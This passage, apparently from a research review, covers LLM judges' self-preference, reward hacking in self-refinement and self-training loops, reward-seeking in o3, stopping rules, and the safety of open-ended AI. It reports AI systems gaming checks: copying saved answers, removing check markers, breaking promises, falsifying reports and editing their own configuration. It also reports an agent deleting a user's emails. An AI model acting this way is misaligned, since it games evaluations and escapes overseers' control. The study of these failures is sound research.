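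*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated the two explanations by using questions with checkable answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, seeing each pair in both orders. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, when only one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, it was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still preferred that answer 86% of the time. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this bias.

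Even that figure may not show favouritism, because a model that gets a question wrong may also be unable to judge other answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. In their experiment, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers on MATH500 an average probability of 54% of being the better one. It gave other models' wrong answers 34%, so only 20 points depended on who had written the answer. (This comparison covers just 20 problems.)

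Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiment, self-preference reversed. On one set of articles, GPT-4 favoured its own weaker summaries 49% of the time and other models' weaker summaries 67% of the time. GPT-5 decided which summaries were weaker, so these labels could be wrong too.

Two tests of newer judges also disagree. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own texts 0.86 points higher than other models' texts on average, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The paper reports that apparent self-preference disappeared once other differences were controlled for. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges who had written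 each answer slightly reduced the effect, so hiding the names does little to remove it.

The medical result could come from errors shared by the writer and the judge, as well as from favouritism. A model that has learned a false medical claim will write an answer containing it and then rate that answer as correct. The cause hardly matters for a loop, because the wrong answer gets a high score either way.

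### Scores that rise while quality does not

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested a loop like *Self-Refine* on 23 college application essays. GPT-3.5 acted as both judge and author. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and commented on it, and the author revised it. Three people with a humanities background then rated each version using the same criteria. No rater saw two versions from the same run.

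The judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. People agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but their ratings for depth, detail and style levelled off or fell. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings was smaller with GPT-4.

The gap seems to depend on what the judge is given. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that was given the essay but not the earlier exchange produced scores close to the human ones. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the author and judge were given different numbers of earlier rounds. Showing the judge only the current draft might help, but Pan and colleagues didn't test using a fresh judge to guide the revisions.

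Training on a judge's verdicts can widen the gap much further. In Zhou's main experiment, Qwen3-4B answered questions from GSM8K and judged its own answers. Zhou then trained it with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers were short and tidy but contained faulty arithmetic. When Zhou used the answer key as the reward instead, the gap did not grow and accuracy rose by three points, so the judge's verdicts had caused the gap to widen.

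Accuracy was this low because Zhou had the model answer in a format that left little room for reasoning. This matters because of a simple limit on the gap:

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a) × F − a × M

Here, a is accuracy, F is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and M is the share of right answers that it rejects. The gap cannot exceed 1 − a, which is 80 points for a model with 20% accuracy but only 10 points for one with 90%. When Zhou let the model reason, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was 9 points. The danger is therefore greatest on problems that a model usually gets wrong, which are also the ones where improvement would be most useful.

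The outcome also depends on chance. In a repetition with Gemma-3-12B, three of five runs produced inflated scores and two did not.

A change to a prompt can also raise a judge's scores without improving the work being judged. Wahi describes a production system in which one prompt edit raised the judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edit introduced vocabulary that the judge favored, but the system was no more precise at finding defects. Such an edit affects every later answer until someone undoes it.

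Agents with access to files may be able to score well by copying the answers instead of fooling the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that found the expected answers among saved results and copied them, getting a perfect score on 47 contract-analysis tasks. Without file access or the saved results, the score was 68.1%. This resembles the case of the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed the markers its check relied on.

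### Blind spots that judges share

If self-training exploited only the quirks of one judge, a different judge would catch the errors. Zhou had other models judge the answers from the GSM8K experiment:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, whose verdicts guided the training | 65 | 91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 57 |
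| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 92 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44 | 55 |
| Qwen3-4B solves the problem itself and compares answers | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Training against one judge also made the errors more convincing to the others. However, three judges with these acceptance rates would unanimously accept 47% of the wrong answers even if their mistakes were independent, so most of the panel's failure comes from how lenient each judge is. Shared errors add another eight points. The evidence for shared errors is stronger on the programming problems, where three judges unanimously accepted 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate expected from independent mistakes.

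*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds a similar overlap without any training against a judge. Three language models reviewed 92 health benchmark cases that another judging model had got wrong. They gave the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, compared with 28% expected by chance.

### Training that favours the grader over users and developers

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to predict what the grader rewards and do that, which is a more general strategy than exploiting particular errors. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this strategy reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

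The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore created a conflict. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader preferred one coding style, such as compact list expressions, while OpenAI's leadership preferred the alternative, explicit loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If R is the share of programs that use compact expressions, then

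gap = R(grader prefers them) − R(leadership prefers them)

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. Comparing two copies cancels out the model's existing biases, such as a general preference for loops.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison, but in three of four tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models sided more with the grader as training went on, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the models'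 preference between them changed much less.

Another experiment made honesty conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then needed the tool to complete its work. The documents described the grader as favouring task completion and OpenAI's leadership as favouring honesty, or the reverse.

| Promises broken (%) | Grader favours task completion | Grader favours honesty |
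|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40 | 24 |
| Late version of o3 | 87 | 9 |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it trained on any documents, so 87% was its normal rate. It kept its promise most of the time only when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

These results apply to intermediate versions of o3, and the trend was clear on only two of the four main coding tests. Højmark and colleagues also considered other explanations, such as later versions learning the documents better, and found that none accounted for the change. A more accurate grader would not necessarily prevent reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's verdict gets the highest score, so training does not discourage the behavior.

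### When to stop

Stopping a loop early gives the generator fewer chances to exploit the evaluator, and it saves money if the real gains have ended. But most loops run for a fixed number of rounds. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, developed a rule for when to stop and which earlier version to return.

The rule uses the same validation questions that the loop already uses to compare each new version with the current one. For every question, X is 1 if the new version fixes a wrong answer, −1 if it spoils a right one and 0 otherwise. The rule multiplies together one factor per question:

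factor = 1 + λ(ε − X)

Here ε is the smallest average gain that would justify another round, set at one percentage point, and λ controls how strongly each result counts. With λ = 0.2, one of the fixed values tested, a spoiled answer gives a factor of 1.202, a corrected one 0.802 and an unchanged one 1.002. The product of these factors measures the evidence that worthwhile improvement has ended.

Suppose a new version spoils 20 of 200 answers and fixes 10. The evidence for stopping grows about sixfold. Two such rounds in a row multiply it by 38, which is above the main experiments' threshold of 20, so the loop stops. If the new version had fixed 20 and spoiled 10, the evidence would have shrunk to about a tenth of its previous value. An early run of successes could therefore hide a later stall, so the rule starts a new count in every round and uses whichever count is highest. It takes the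 round in which that count began as its estimate of when improvement ended, and returns the version from just before that round.

The main experiments used a variant of the rule that adjusts λ during the run. They applied it to SkillOpt, a system in which a language model repeatedly edits a document of task instructions.

| | SearchQA | GSM8K | OfficeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in the full run | 40 | 40 | 16 |
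| Round at which the rule stopped | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Version returned, by round | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Tokens saved (%) | 91.6 | 89.8 | 48.4 |
| Test accuracy before the loop (%) | 77.2 | 84.0 | 14.5 |
| Test accuracy, early stop (%) | 82.4 | 97.4 | 32.6 |
| Test accuracy, full run (%) | 82.0 | 98.2 | 33.7 |

Nearly all the improvement on SearchQA and GSM8K came in the first round, so the rest of the run was mostly wasted. The OfficeQA comparison is less certain because it has only 172 test questions, and the true difference could be several points either way. On SpreadsheetBench, validation accuracy rose from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, and the rule correctly let the loop continue.

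On LiveMath, the rule stopped the loop at round 8. In the full run, round 16 produced an instruction to answer "A" without reasoning, which scored well because "A" was often the right option. The rule prevented this exploit only because a long stretch without progress came before it. The rule measures progress by the loop's own scores, so if a model started fooling the evaluator straight away, as in Zhou's self-training experiment, the rule would let the loop continue.

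The statistical guarantee is also modest. At the main setting, if every round offers a worthwhile gain, the average time before a false alarm is at least 20 rounds, half the length of the longer runs.

### Remedies and their costs

Most developers now avoid relying on an unaided judge. In the survey by Chen, Wang and Qu, almost every new self-critique system uses some outside signal, such as running code or searching documents. Where a judge is still necessary, there are several ways to limit the damage:

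| Remedy | Cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | New tasks and extra evaluations | The same judge repeats its errors on the new tasks |
| Judge from another model family | Access to a second model | Both models accept the same wrong answer |
| Several judges | At least one call per judge | Errors that all the judges share |
| Reference answers | Someone has to write them and keep them from the agent | The judge marks down good answers that differ from the reference |
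| Judge solves the problem first | A full solution to each problem | The judge cannot solve it, or there is no single answer to compare |
| Pairwise comparison | Six comparisons for four candidates, 120 for 16 | Bias towards one position or style, and errors on close pairs |
| Human spot checks | Skilled people's time | Small samples miss rare errors, and people make mistakes too |

Held-out tests can take fairly little computation if the loop runs them only on its winners. In each of Farmer's program searches, scoring up to 500 candidates took about 5,000 simulated episodes, while testing the winners of the ten generations took at most 1,000 new episodes. A judge needs a held-out test too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that agreed with people 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune its prompt, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

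A judge from another model family avoids direct self-preference, although *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them. When Zhou trained a Qwen model on a Llama judge's verdicts, the judge's acceptance rate still ended up 40 percentage points above the model's true accuracy. Training against three judges at once was no safer. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and a fourth judge not used in training accepted 85% of them, up from 56%.

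A panel doesn't necessarily beat its best member even without such training. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the median verdict of three judges was never more accurate than the best single judge and was up to 12.8 points less accurate. The comparison slightly favours the single judge, because the researchers used the same data to pick it.

Reference answers help most when a question has only one right answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), they raised a judge's balanced accuracy from 64.5% to 91.9% on 500 pairs. Part of this gain is automatic, since a correct answer repeats the reference. On summaries, which can be good in many ways, a judge with a reference summary wrongly flagged correct sentences and did no better overall than one without it.

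Having the judge solve the problem first produced the largest improvement in Zhou's experiments. Qwen3-4B still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%, even though the proposed answer was visible throughout. The model had evidently been able to check these problems, but the proposed answer had influenced its judgment.

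That experiment was unusually favourable, because the judge could reason and solved 93% of the problems, while the generator had little room to reason and solved 20%. On the programming problems, solving each problem first helped an 8B judge but made the 1.7B judge slightly worse, because most of the 1.7B judge's solutions were wrong. Training on the stricter verdicts prevented false progress, but accuracy stayed about the same.

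Pairwise comparison helps mainly by breaking ties. On 7,000 pairs of answers, Landesberg had GPT-5 choose the better one directly instead of scoring each separately. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and selection achieved 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21%. Some very easy pairs inflated both figures, and the advantage was less consistent when the judge chose among four answers with a limited number of calls. Among pairs that had tied under separate scoring, direct comparison was right 94% of the time when the quality difference was large and 66% when it was small.

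Human checks can catch errors that all the judges share. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents cheat on machine learning tasks, two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then reviewed a small set of mostly difficult cases. Where the two judges agreed, their verdict matched the human one in only 18 of 23 cases, so agreement between judges does not prove they are right. Human checks are expensive, though. Pan and colleagues paid raters $25 an hour and needed three for every version of an essay.

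People are therefore more likely to find the problem by checking winning outputs than by checking random ones. In the example at the start of this section, one output in 1,000 fools the judge, so someone who checked 100 random outputs would miss the problem nine times out of ten. But with 1,000 candidates per run, 63% of the winners are false. Someone who checked the winners of five separate runs would find the problem more than 99% of the time, provided they could recognise a false winner.

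## Whether any of these systems is open-ended

A stopping rule makes sense for a loop that eventually runs out of improvements. Some researchers hope to build systems that never run out, which they call open-ended. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness in a way that an experiment could test. An observer watches a system's outputs and tries to predict the next ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable.

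### The definition

Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t outputs. The two conditions are:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning at any point, there would always be later outputs that were harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the history makes any given future output easier to predict. Suppose the observer's error in predicting output T after seeing t outputs is T − t. After ten outputs, the error is 10 for the 20th output and 20 for the 30th, so the outputs are novel. After five more, the error for the 20th falls to 5, so the outputs are also learnable.

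A screen that repeats the same ten pictures isn't novel, because an observer who has learned the sequence stops making errors. Random noise isn't novel either. Nobody can predict the individual dots, but once the observer knows that every pattern of dots is equally likely, the average error stays the same for all later frames rather than rising. If someone keeps switching the screen to an arbitrary new kind of pattern, each switch may surprise the observer, but the sequence isn't learnable because the earlier patterns don't help predict the next one.

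Taken literally, the learnability condition is not met if even one output teaches the observer nothing. Hughes and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker version, in which a longer history only has to be likely to reduce the observer's error.

### Who is watching, and for how long

Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could learn nothing from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might find nothing new in them. For an engineering student, they could be both novel and learnable. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo kept finding strategies that surprised expert players, who improved by studying them. Someone who already knew perfect play would not be surprised, and an average player would eventually find the moves too unusual to learn from.

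Whether a system counts as open-ended can also change with time. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in simulated 3D worlds, had 25 billion possible tasks to practise on, but its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended, with a time horizon of about one month. The observer's memory can also set a limit. Someone reading Wikipedia in a well-chosen order will keep finding new, understandable articles until they start to forget earlier articles that later ones build on.

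The measure of error determines which features matter. A student following another lab's papers would try to predict the methods, not the fonts. Automated measures also require this choice. *Cultural Alien Sampler* (2025), about a system that generates art, measures novelty with embeddings and acknowledges that the choice of embedding represents the observer's perspective. Some measures also cover only the novelty half of the definition and leave out learnability. The "open-endedness score" in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures how different a simulation looks from its earlier stages, so a simulation that kept changing arbitrarily could score well without being learnable.

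### Older accounts of open-endedness

The term "open-ended" comes from artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in software and other artificial systems. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) summarises an influential account by Banzhaf and colleagues. On this account, an open-ended system must keep producing changes that require a new model of the system, or new concepts for building models. Variation within a fixed model does not count, and it does not matter whether anyone can predict the changes. For example, a new kind of physics in a simulated world would require a new model, but a wider gap in a bridge would not.

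*Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) explains that Stepney and Hickinbotham doubt a fixed measure can capture open-endedness, because an open-ended system will eventually do things the measure was not designed to capture. Hughes and colleagues disagree because they think an observer outside the system makes measurement possible.

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that the steps towards an ambitious goal often don't resemble it, so a search that rewards only closeness to the goal will discard them. Their best-known example is Picbreeder, a website where people evolved images by repeatedly choosing their favourites from a set of mutated ones. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that evolution aimed directly at an image already found on Picbreeder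 fails to reproduce it. Adding quality-diversity search helps, and another optimisation method works well if the structure of the image-generating network is given in advance.

The definition by Hughes and colleagues allows a fixed objective. They consider AlphaGo open-ended for expert players, although its only objective was to win at Go.

### Applying the definition to three systems

Hughes and colleagues mention Promptbreeder and FunSearch as open-ended systems, but they don't test either against the definition of open-endedness. Whether the two systems meet it depends on what the observer tries to predict.

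For a prompt that evolves on one benchmark, the natural choice is its accuracy. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so novelty must end, and the experiments described earlier suggest that it often ends soon. The wording might stay surprising for longer because it can drift, as in Promptbreeder's prompt about a million dollars. But if earlier drift doesn't help predict later drift, the sequence isn't learnable.

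OMNI-EPIC is a better candidate. Its archive of tasks can keep growing, and new tasks build on old ones, so someone who has read more of the archive should be better at guessing what comes next. However, the main run with trained agents added only 22 tasks, far too few to tell whether novelty lasts. The simulator and the robot's few abilities also eventually limit how novel the tasks can be. Hughes and colleagues predict that POET, an earlier system that evolved environments together with the agents that had to master them, will likewise stall once its agents can handle every terrain it can generate.

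Program search on a fixed problem has a best possible score, even if nobody knows it. Long stretches without progress are common. In the bin-packing experiments of *From Search to Signal* (2026), six of seven runs in each condition went through at least 100 consecutive groups of new programs without a better score. The programs may still have used different methods, so an observer who studies the algorithms could keep learning after the scores stop improving. A search that moves on to new problems, such as cap sets in higher and higher dimensions, might also stay novel for longer.

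To test any of these systems, researchers would first have to choose the observer, the outputs to predict and the measure of error. Hughes and colleagues suggest people, language models or a statistical learning algorithm as observers. The researchers could then save copies of the observer's predictive model after, say, 100, 200 and 400 outputs and test every copy on the same later outputs. If the system is open-ended, each copy's error should rise for outputs further in the future, and the copies that had seen more outputs should make smaller errors. The experiment would need several runs, because the conditions concern average error. A successful test would establish open-endedness only for the length of the runs.

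### Novelty without improvement

A system could pass this test without getting better at anything. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, therefore propose measuring how much useful information an agent has gained. For a reward level ρ, they define

B(ρ) = the least information about the environment needed to choose an action with an expected reward of at least ρ

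An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards for which B grows in proportion to time. If there are only 1,000 possible actions, B can never exceed about 10 bits, the information needed to pick out one of them. The number of possible prompts of limited length is also finite, so searching for the best one cannot be open-ended in this sense, although the limit on B could be thousands of bits.

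An infinite number of actions isn't enough either, if each one reveals nothing about the others. Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment amounts to an endless row of switches with hidden values, about 84% of them negative. The agent turns on any finite set of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus noise. An agent that only ever considers the first 50 switches can use at most 50 bits of information, while one that considers them all at once turns on too many with negative values. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an agent can succeed by gradually considering more switches. Their theory covers only bandit problems, in which an action doesn't change the environment, so it doesn't yet apply to an agent that builds on its own earlier work.

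### Measurements over long runs

The three recent experiments below measured whether systems driven by language models keep producing variety, but none tested an observer's predictions. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk to one another for 1,000 rounds without a topic or goal. They did this three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and used embeddings to compare the conversation's meaning over time.

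The conversations' vocabulary kept growing, but their meaning stayed close to where it began. In the last 500 rounds, the average distance from the first ten rounds was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means the same direction in the embedding space. Reddit discussions with matching topics and lengths moved further from their starting points. Thirteen kinds of change to the system, including mixing models from different companies, did not reliably help. Raising Phi-4's temperature from 0 to 2 made its vocabulary about 36 times as large but its meanings less varied. These conversations had no evaluator and no new outside information, so the results are better evidence about a model running on its own than about a search like AlphaEvolve.

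Earle and colleagues recreated Picbreeder with Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of its users. In each of 2,000 sessions, the model started from random images or one in the shared archive, chose parents over 20 generations and published a result. The team repeated this six times and compared the archives with the human one. Higher scores are better:

| Who chose the images | Match to everyday objects | Visual variety | Variety of meaning |
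|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

Without a personality description, Gemini built an archive that was hardly more varied than one built by random choice and contained dozens of near-copies. Giving it one of 1,000 personality descriptions in each session brought variety close to the human level, but 10–20% of the images in those archives were noisy, uninterpretable patterns, which may have inflated the scores. People also seemed to make larger leaps between images. One human line of images went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while Gemini went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then a similar car.

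*TerraLingua* (2026) gave agents a reason to build on earlier work. They lived in a simulated world for at most 100 steps each, needed food to survive, and could leave written notes for others to read and change. Runs lasted up to 3,000 steps. In the main version, populations survived for an average of 1,671 steps and wrote 5.3 notes per agent. When agents couldn't read the notes, populations lasted longer but wrote only 3.3 per agent. Agents told to be creative wrote 9.6 notes each but neglected to find food, and their populations died out after 108 steps on average.

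Claude models then rated each note's novelty and traced which earlier notes had influenced it. One line of notes developed from records of first meetings into a plan for sharing energy. Lines like this suggest that earlier notes could help an observer predict later ones. However, most notes were not very novel, and the ratings depend on a language model's judgement.

### The argument that superhuman AI must be open-ended

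Hughes and colleagues think open-endedness is more than a desirable extra. Their argument has four steps:

1. Artificial superhuman intelligence can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level no person can match.
2. People gain new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so an AI that outdoes them must be capable of it too.
3. Training on a fixed collection of human data is unlikely to produce this ability. Such data rarely records how discoveries came about, and making discoveries requires continual adjustment to one's own results.
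4. The quickest route is therefore to put a model in a loop where it proposes ideas, tests them against evidence and learns from the results.

Step 2 depends on which tasks count. An AI could outperform everyone at diagnosis, translation and driving without ever inventing anything. If the tasks include making discoveries without end, the definition already contains the conclusion. The step also depends on who observes the system. If a superhuman AI made discoveries that nobody could follow, it would no longer be learnable for people, and so not open-ended for them. Hughes and colleagues accept this, so superhuman AI need only be open-ended for some observer, possibly the AI itself.

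Step 3 is a prediction. Hughes and colleagues concede that a sufficient dataset could exist but argue that nobody could collect it efficiently in advance. OpenAI's October 2026 mathematical results count somewhat against this prediction, since most came from single prompts. But making many discoveries doesn't show that the model could keep making them indefinitely, and its training may have involved a lot of trial and error.

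Another objection is that a loop in which the model's weights never change, as in most of the systems described so far, might only reach what its model is already likely to write. Hughes and colleagues themselves argue that a model trained on fixed data isn't open-ended for an observer who can learn to predict that data. They add that a changing prompt could still let the model combine ideas in new ways, if something outside it checks the results. *TerraLingua* argues that when the weights are fixed, any growth in complexity has to come from what agents leave in their shared environment.

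A fixed program with unlimited storage can in principle carry out any computation, so fixed weights do not impose a strict mathematical limit. The practical limit is harder to judge. FunSearch found its record cap set with a fixed model, but it needed an external evaluator. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), an agent that set its own goals kept repeating tasks and failed to identify what was worth remembering. The paper proposes training models specifically for open-ended work. Retraining a model on its loop's discoveries might also expand what the loop can find, although the self-training experiments described earlier often reduced variety.

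### Safety when the outputs are meant to surprise

If a system produces endless surprises, its developers cannot know in advance what it will do. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes this as a tension between creativity and control. It distinguishes what the designers want, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary machine learning, the reward is usually a direct translation of the designers' goal, but in open-ended search it is often a guess about what will lead to interesting results. The outcome can therefore differ more from what the designers wanted.

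Ecoffet and colleagues use the example of biological evolution, treated as if its purpose were to create beneficial intelligence. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, and produced people who pursue food and sex even when doing so does not help them survive or reproduce. But they credit this mismatch with much of what people value, such as justice and art for its own sake. Forcing agents to pursue exactly what the search rewards might therefore remove some of the benefits of open-ended search.

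Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that, by the definition of open-endedness, a system that passes a safety test today may produce something dangerous later. Under common measures of error, a larger error means that the observer gave the output a lower probability. Novelty therefore implies that some later outputs will be less predictable than the ones testers have considered, whatever they know today.

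This argument doesn't show that the later outputs will be harmful, since an endless series of surprising poems would also be novel. It also applies only to an observer who has stopped learning, because someone who keeps watching a learnable system will get better at predicting it. The argument is therefore a stronger case against relying on a single test before release than against building such systems.

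Sheth and colleagues support their concern with reported incidents involving the AI agent OpenClaw. In one, the agent began deleting a user's emails after it lost an earlier instruction to ask first, and the user could not stop it remotely. In another, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the effect on its behaviour for two weeks. Neither agent was fully open-ended, but both incidents show that a long-running system can lose or change the rules meant to guide it.

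Sheth and colleagues suggest responding with monitors that use little compute and pass suspicious outputs to more capable ones, repeated safety tests during a run, and overseers that evolve along with the system. They also propose keeping the search close to behaviour known to be safe, or limiting how much each output may differ from the last. Hughes and colleagues emphasise systems that explain their discoveries, because people need to understand those discoveries to guide the system.

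Each response has a drawback. Limits on change reduce the novelty the system is supposed to produce, and Sheth and colleagues argue that developers cannot maximise speed, novelty and safety together. They would accept weaker guarantees for art and games than for medicine or robotics. An overseer that evolves may keep up with new behaviour, but if it is a language model, it can also share the system's blind spots. Human review avoids some of these errors, but the system must then run slowly enough for people to understand its outputs.
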